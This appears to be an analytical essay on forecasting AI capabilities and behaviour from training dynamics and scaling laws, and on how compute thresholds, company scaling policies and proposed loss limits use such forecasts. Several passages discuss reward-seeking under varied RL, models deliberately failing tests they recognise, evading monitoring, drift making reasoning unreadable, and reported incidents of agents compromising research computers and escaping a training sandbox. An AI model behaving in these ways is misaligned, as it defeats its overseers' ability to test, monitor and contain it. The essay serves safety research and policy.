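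Tracking a training run is easier than forecasting it, however, because the covariance changes during training and the equation requires its current value at every step. To forecast a whole run from its starting point, we need an extra assumption about how the covariance will change.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives such a forecast. Its authors start from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning but not RL, and use an equation of the same family. If a share π of responses has a trait and those responses earn *g* more reward on average, the trait's log-odds *L* change at a rate of

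$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

The factor π appears because training acts only on responses the model produces. The factor 1 − π appears because RL compares each response with the average for its group, so a trait every response shares gains no advantage. The researchers fitted the product κη, a learning constant for the whole training recipe, to a single run.

In a companion equation, the reward rises at a rate of κησ<sub>*R*</sub>, where σ<sub>*R*</sub> is the standard deviation of rewards within a group of responses to the same prompt. When all the responses earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Over 318 runs, the predicted gains in the different components of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, so they accounted for about 62 per cent of the variation. The researchers used such predictions to design filters and changes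 to the reward that reduced formulaic structure and needless formatting.

This is a real forecast of behaviour from a derived equation with one fitted constant, and developers used it to change a model. But the habits were harmless, and they were common enough to measure in a small sample. The same equation implies that rare traits are much harder to forecast. The table shows how long a trait takes to reach half of all responses if its reward advantage stays the same.

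| Share of responses at the start | Time to reach 50%, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 76 |
| 0.01% | 754 |

A developer who overestimates the starting share of a rare trait tenfold will therefore expect it to take over almost ten times too early. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* gives another reason the starting model matters, describing "rich-get-richer" dynamics in RL. The group focuses on the alignment-related properties a model already has when heavy RL begins. If Geodesic is right, removing an unwanted trait before RL could be much easier than training against it later.

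### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied RL will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Part of the reasoning concerns how much practice each skill gets. If a developer spreads a million training episodes evenly over 10 environments, a skill that is useful in only one of them gets 100,000 episodes of practice, compared with 100 if there are 10,000 environments. A strategy such as working out what the grader rewards can get practice from all million episodes in either case.

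*Physics of RL*, a forum post, explores the same idea in a toy model. The model divides attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that don't. Each approach has its own success rate in each environment, which rises as the approach is used. Some of the improvement transfers to other environments, and both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win either by starting out more successful and spreading before the direct skill catches up, or by starting equally successful and improving much faster. With many similar environments, the equations have the same form, but transfer makes learning effectively faster. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage, it takes over when the number of environments exceeds a critical value.

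This critical number rises as the starting probability of reward-seeking falls, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. Suppose the critical number is 100 environments when one attempt in 100 is reward-seeking, and it triples with each tenfold drop in the starting probability. It would then be 8,100 when one attempt in a million is reward-seeking. A low starting probability may therefore offer little protection if developers keep adding environments.

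The author then ran simulations in which the environments differed from one another, arranging them in three ways. Reward-seeking still increased with diversity, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills. Most of the argument depends on these two conditions. The author also calls several other assumptions strong and unrealistic, including that attempts divide sharply into two kinds and that the two kinds of skill don't transfer to each other within an environment.

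Readers questioned the conditions. One pointed out that if reward-seeking relies on the direct skill in each environment anyway, the extra reasoning adds work without any benefit, so training shouldn't favour it. Another suggested that drives specific to one setting might make the best strategy easier to notice and learn. The discussion also gave arithmetic as an example of a skill that transfers widely without being a form of reward-seeking. Varied training could therefore produce a model with better general skills and no particular tendency to optimise for its grader.

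The available experiments don't settle this. Reward-seeking grew during o3's training, while vigji found no growth in Olmo 3, but neither comparison isolated the effect of environment variety. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test. Researchers would take small language models, measure or set the advantage and transfer of each strategy, and train the models on larger and smaller sets of environments. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should take over from a lower starting rate in the larger sets. *Physics of RL* calls it hopeless to test the assumptions one by one on existing commercial runs.

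Nobody has measured the constants for a leading model. Until someone does, the prediction is a reason to look for reward-seeking when a developer broadens its RL training, but it can't support a claim that a given model is free of reward-seeking.

### From common traits to rare acts

Classical learning theory does offer guarantees of the kind a safety claim needs. Suppose training could have produced any of *H* different networks, and the one it did produce made no errors on *n* independent examples. Then with confidence 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is below

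$$\frac{\ln H+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2<sup>16,000,000,000</sup> possible settings, so ln *H* is about 11 billion. To guarantee an error rate below one in a million, a developer would need about 11 quadrillion examples. If the developer instead fixes the network first and tests it on fresh examples, *H* is 1 and, at 95 per cent confidence, the formula reduces to the rule of three. Three million successful tests are enough in that case, so the theorem is far weaker than ordinary testing for this purpose.

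Theorists have proved much tighter limits. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues published meaningful limits for language models in 2023. But these concern average errors in predicting text and, like the query forecasts of Jones and colleagues, don't hold when attackers choose the inputs.

Theories of RL have a different problem with rare acts, which training may never sample. Suppose a model would commit some harmful act once in a billion responses, and an RL run samples 10 million. The act has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing during training, so the run will almost certainly neither punish nor reward it. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, at one response each, the act would occur about once every ten days.

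When an act does appear occasionally, chance can determine whether RL reinforces or suppresses it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes models that had to learn when to stop trying a key, which usually works, and switch to a hammer. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the text the models learned from, they learned to use it in 9 of 10 runs with small groups of responses. When it was rarer, RL kept rewarding the key and reduced the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half. Whether a decision improved depended mainly on whether the run as a whole "took off", and hardly on how often the model had tried the hammer at that decision. An equation for the average trait would not capture this difference between runs.

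Here the rare act was the right one. A rare harmful act that sometimes earns a high reward could also die out in one training run and take over in another, and a developer who has trained one model has seen only one of these outcomes.

Theory can also show that a safeguard is weaker than it looks. Koller (2026) proves in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that RL with verifiable rewards allows a model's written reasoning to drift without limit from ordinary language, while supervised fine-tuning does not. A second theorem shows that developers can't restrict this drift without also restricting the expected reward. The first theorem establishes only that drift is possible. In experiments, drift appeared when RL taught a model new kinds of reasoning task, but not when the base model could already produce the behaviour. Even so, a safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning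 can't assume that the reasoning will stay readable through more RL.

Training a model on one trait changes others, so an act that never appears in training can still become more or less common. Predicting this spillover is at an early stage. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports a contest based on 24 traits. Researchers had fine-tuned models to show more or less of each trait and measured the effect on all 24. They invited outsiders to predict the results or to write a theory, which Claude then converted into predictions.

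The score was a rank correlation, with a practical maximum of about 0.85. The winning outside entry, Quine, scored 0.36 if the organisers ignored the 672 results it had left blank, and 0.28 if they counted those as predictions of no effect. On the second count, one of the organisers' own theories, based on human psychology, scored highest at 0.30. These traits were common enough to measure directly. For an act too rare to appear in training or testing, a developer would have to predict the spillover without any measurements to correct the prediction.

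## How do AI safety decisions use extrapolation now?

Without a theory that covers rare harms, lawmakers and companies rely on cruder methods. They use training compute to decide when legal requirements apply, repeat their tests as models grow, and since November 2026 have been debating a limit on pretraining loss. The weakest part of all three is the assumption that an easily measured quantity tracks danger.

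### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers of models above that threshold must publish a report with each new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

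At 20 tokens per parameter, 10<sup>25</sup> operations will train a model with about 290 billion parameters, and 10<sup>26</sup> one with about 910 billion.

Caputo objects that such laws assume pretraining drives capability, while companies are turning to other methods such as longer reasoning. He wrote in early 2025, when pretraining seemed to be reaching a limit. OpenAI's later loss figures suggest that it wasn't, but his objection doesn't depend on there being a limit. Epoch AI, writing with policy staff at Google DeepMind, estimated that pretraining used 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its Act. OpenAI's o1 then probably needed less than 10 per cent more compute than GPT-4o, but it scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, o1 scored 95 per cent and GPT-4o scored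 50.

A developer can also train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. A rule that counts only the student's training leaves out most of the compute that produced its abilities. Tools such as web search and programming environments add further ability without any training compute.

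Lawmakers anticipated some of this. SB 53 counts the compute for fine-tuning and RL, the EU counts the generation of synthetic training data, and the European Commission can designate a model below its threshold. But both laws still count every operation equally, and models below a fixed threshold become more capable as methods improve. At the rate that Patel and Han measured on small models, a model just under the threshold today would match one trained three years ago with almost seven times as much compute. If the reported compute for Anthropic's 2026 models includes RL, most of them fall below California's threshold, so the state's reporting duty for new models doesn't cover them.

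Epoch AI and its co-writers still see a use for compute thresholds. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use. Auditors can check the figure afterwards, and it is comparable across companies. That is enough for choosing which models to examine, since the developers that use the most compute will probably keep producing the most capable models. But being below the threshold is not enough to show that a model is safe.

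### Buffers in company policies

Companies' own policies have relied more on testing at intervals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months if that came sooner, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute adjusts the raw count for better methods, and the adjustment itself uses a scaling law. One way to calculate it is to ask how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new model's loss:

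$$\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}}}=\left(\frac{L_{\text{old}}-E}{L_{\text{new}}-E}\right)^{1/m}$$

Here *E* is the irreducible loss and *m* is the exponent for compute. RL hardly changes the loss, which is one reason to have a time limit as well.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the interval between tests at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for sixfold. No theory predicts how much new ability a twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase can bring. To allow for growth between tests, a company sets its alarm threshold below the level of ability it considers dangerous. The size of this safety buffer depends on a forecast of how fast the ability can grow.

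Later versions depend less on fixed multiples. In October 2024 Anthropic made the fourfold increase one trigger for a fuller assessment, and six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods another. Its third version, from February 2026, centres on regular risk reports. OpenAI's 2025 framework drops the twofold rule and defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. Google DeepMind's 2025 version keeps the idea of a buffer and allows for more frequent tests or a lower alarm if progress is too fast for the current one.

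Anthropic also follows a single capability score from model to model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, which Anthropic introduced in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. It borrows item response theory from educational testing, which places models and tests on one scale. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ facing a test of difficulty δ has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\theta-\delta)}}$$

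where *s* sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers can therefore estimate θ from whichever tests a model has taken. A bend in the series would warn that progress has sped up, though an index of general ability could miss a jump in one dangerous skill.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI found preliminary evidence on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have hacking abilities at the Critical level of the company's framework, and moved the model to more secure computers. OpenAI acted on a measurement of the model itself, almost a month before release, so it didn't need to forecast far ahead.

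### A common limit on loss

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would limit pretraining loss, which is a result of training, whereas the laws measure compute, which is an input. A more efficient training method can reach a lower loss with the same compute, so a limit on loss would reflect efficiency gains that a limit on compute misses. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers loss for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

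Under the proposal described in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers would promise not to cross shared limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One example of a tool they would need first is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. Developers would also agree on ways to test models and check one another's safety claims.

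Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not give a level for it, say who would check compliance or propose a penalty.

The limit works well for the first two premises of a safety claim, because developers can plan a run that stays within it and measure the loss directly as the run proceeds. It works less well for the link between loss and harm. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself listed four difficulties: losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to any test a developer could act on, they don't reflect progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

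Companies use different tokenizers and measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can currently compare only the slopes of their loss curves, according to Anthropic's reply as reported by oaoage. An independent body could partly solve this problem by measuring every model on the same secret text and reporting loss per character, which would remove the effect of the tokenizer. However, a company that trained on more text of that kind would still have a lower loss without being more capable in general. Mowshowitz argues that comparisons between companies can wait, because the trend across each company's own models is informative by itself.

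It is hard to tell how far away a limit is when the irreducible loss is unknown. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Suppose a company at a loss of 0.76 wants to reach 0.70, and its scaling law for compute has an exponent of 0.178. It needs 1.6 times its present compute if the irreducible loss is zero, about 4 times if it is 0.5, and about 84 times if it is 0.65. The company could therefore reach a limit set at 0.70 in a few months or in several years.

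Pachocki's range is also a forecast about abilities, but it doesn't specify which ones will appear. OpenAI matched its earlier loss values to fluent conversation, expert-level hacking and new mathematics only after it had seen the models do these things, so Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted the matches is still valid. Whoever sets the first limit will have to guess where the next dangerous ability will appear and set the limit well short of that point.

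### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve. He mainly wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He named three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

First, loss doesn't measure the capability that RL adds. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's reply.

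The second is that a developer could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. For example, a model could give 10 per cent of its probability to a token that never occurs in real text. Every other probability would fall by a tenth, adding 0.105 nats to the loss, about three quarters of OpenAI's improvement since GPT-4o. Blocking that token when people use the model restores the other probabilities. A change to the training method with a similar effect would be harder to spot. Larsen and colleagues still consider the loss harder to manipulate than a requirement to write a convincing safety case.

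The third drawback Kaplan sees in a limit on pretraining is that it would push companies towards RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called RL environments, and has some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. The Lucas critique applies here too, because the limit would change the companies' behaviour that produced the old relationship between loss and danger.

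If the trend that Ivanov found in downloadable models also holds for the leading companies, a strict limit on loss could at most halve the rate of progress. But this rough estimate comes from a period without any limit, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that companies would spend the waiting time finding better training methods. The first model after the limit rose could then be a large jump.

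Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Some of this tracking has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute, with outside evaluators working inside the company. Kaplan calls his evidence preliminary and acknowledges that there is no firm science of alignment yet.

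The two companies differ mainly over when a limit can take effect. A developer can forecast loss before spending anything on a run, but loss is a poor measure of danger. The ability to evade monitoring matters far more, but nobody can forecast it well, so a limit on it takes effect only once a model exists. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would be good but worse than other ways of slowing down, and could be part of a better scheme. That seems right to me, provided nobody treats a model within the limit as safe.

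Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers capability thresholds. He wants to block the training or release of models that reach them without matching safety improvements, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). He also announced that Anthropic would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

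### A claim about ten times the compute

Suppose a developer claims that a model trained with ten times the compute of its latest one will stay below a dangerous level of hacking ability. The latest model has a loss of 2.12 and succeeds in 1.2 per cent of its attempts to break into a realistic copy of a company's network. The developer considers a success rate of 30 per cent dangerous.

The developer's scaling law has an irreducible loss of 1.82 and an exponent of 0.178, and gives a forecast loss of about 2.02. The developer converts this loss to a success rate with a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, with its midpoint at a loss of 1.90 and a steepness *k* of 20. The forecast success rate is 8.5 per cent. On the same curve, reaching 30 per cent would take about 150 times the present compute, so the margin looks generous. The table shows how the forecast changes if one assumption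 is different.

| Difference from the developer's assumptions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5% |
| The loss is 0.02 lower than forecast | 12% |
| Better data and methods triple the effective compute | 16% |
| New RL helps as much as it helped o1 on the science questions | 25% |
| Ability rises twice as steeply from here on (*k* = 40) | 41% |
| New RL helps as much as it helped o1 on the mathematics test | 64% |

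The two RL rows add o1's gains over GPT-4o, measured in log-odds, to the forecast. Gains in hacking could be smaller or larger, and the loss curve doesn't show which.

A fitted law can supply most of the evidence about a model's loss, but only if it fits well, it has successfully forecast the loss of a larger model left out of the fit, and the new run uses the same design and data as the fitted models. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast extrapolated over much more than a factor of ten in compute.

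The law for ability has much weaker support. On the assumed curve, an earlier model with a tenth of the latest model's compute would succeed in 0.06 per cent of attempts. If the developer ran a thousand attempts with each model, it would see about 12 successes from the latest and probably one or none from the earlier one, which is far too few to establish how steep the curve is.

Knowing something about how the task works would help here. Suppose a break-in requires five steps, such as finding a flaw and stealing a password, and the model has the same independent chance of completing each. An overall success rate of 1.2 per cent then means that it completes each step 41 per cent of the time, and it would reach the dangerous level if that per-step rate rose to 79 per cent. The developer can measure a rate of 41 per cent accurately with a few hundred trials and track it as it rises. If one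 step is much harder than the rest, experts can concentrate on it. This is a simple theory of one task, and the developer still has to check whether failures at different steps have a common cause.

To show that the test tracks the harm, the developer needs evidence that the copied network resembles real ones, that the model had the tools an attacker would give it, and that it was trying to succeed. A model that recognises the test might fail deliberately. To rule this out, researchers would have to examine the model's internals, as they did when they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, or train the model specifically to do its best at hacking and see whether its score rises sharply.

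The last premise compares the error with the margin. In log-odds, the forecast of 8.5 per cent is 1.5 below the dangerous level. If past forecasts of this kind had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of crossing that level is about 0.1 per cent. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 6 per cent. Few developers have enough past forecasts of dangerous abilities to know which standard deviation applies.

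### Can small steps replace long forecasts?

The developer can avoid relying on most of this forecast by testing during the run and stopping early. Here are the success rates it would find at each doubling if its curve is right, and if ability rises twice as steeply:

| Compute, relative to the latest model | Forecast curve | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 14.5% |
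| 8 | 7.3% | 33% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 41% |

A result of 14.5 per cent instead of 4.4 at four times the compute would be a clear reason to stop while the model was still below the dangerous level. The developer needs to trust its curve only as far as the next test. For abilities that grow gradually and that tests measure well, staged scaling makes long extrapolation largely unnecessary.

Developers still have to forecast a short way ahead, because the alarm has to go off before the danger arrives. A developer that tests at every fourfold increase in compute can set its alarm at about 10 per cent if each increase can add at most 1.3 to the log-odds. If each increase can add 2.6, as on the steeper curve, the alarm has to be set at about 3 per cent.

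Testing halfway through a run also underestimates what the model could do, because RL and the final cut in the learning rate are still to come. A fair test therefore requires putting a copy of the half-trained model through a shortened version of both. Training complete models at two and four times the present compute would be more reliable, but would add 60 per cent to the cost of the tenfold run.

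Staged scaling fails if every test shares a flaw. If three tests each miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time, all three will miss it 0.8 per cent of the time if the misses are independent, but up to 20 per cent of the time if they happen because the model recognises tests. Developers may also run out of useful tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest survey of public models, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

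Testing on a fixed schedule is riskier when progress is fast. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI's models before 2026, loss fell by about 0.006 between quarterly tests, which on the developer's curve raises the odds of a successful break-in by about 12 per cent. At the later rate, loss falls by 0.039 and the odds more than double. New tools or better prompts can also raise the odds without any training that would trigger a test.

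A model can also do harm before anyone finishes testing it. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments after it found that agents had compromised its research computers. In September, an agent escaped from a training sandbox. When training itself is dangerous, the developer needs evidence before the next step begins that its containment will hold. It has to forecast the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, or build containment strong enough for a model much more capable than it expects.

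Stopping one run may not slow a company down much either. After OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59 per cent within a week, but The Next Web reports that increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. A developer that stops a run at a warning therefore has to decide how its other models may use the spare computing power, and test those models too.
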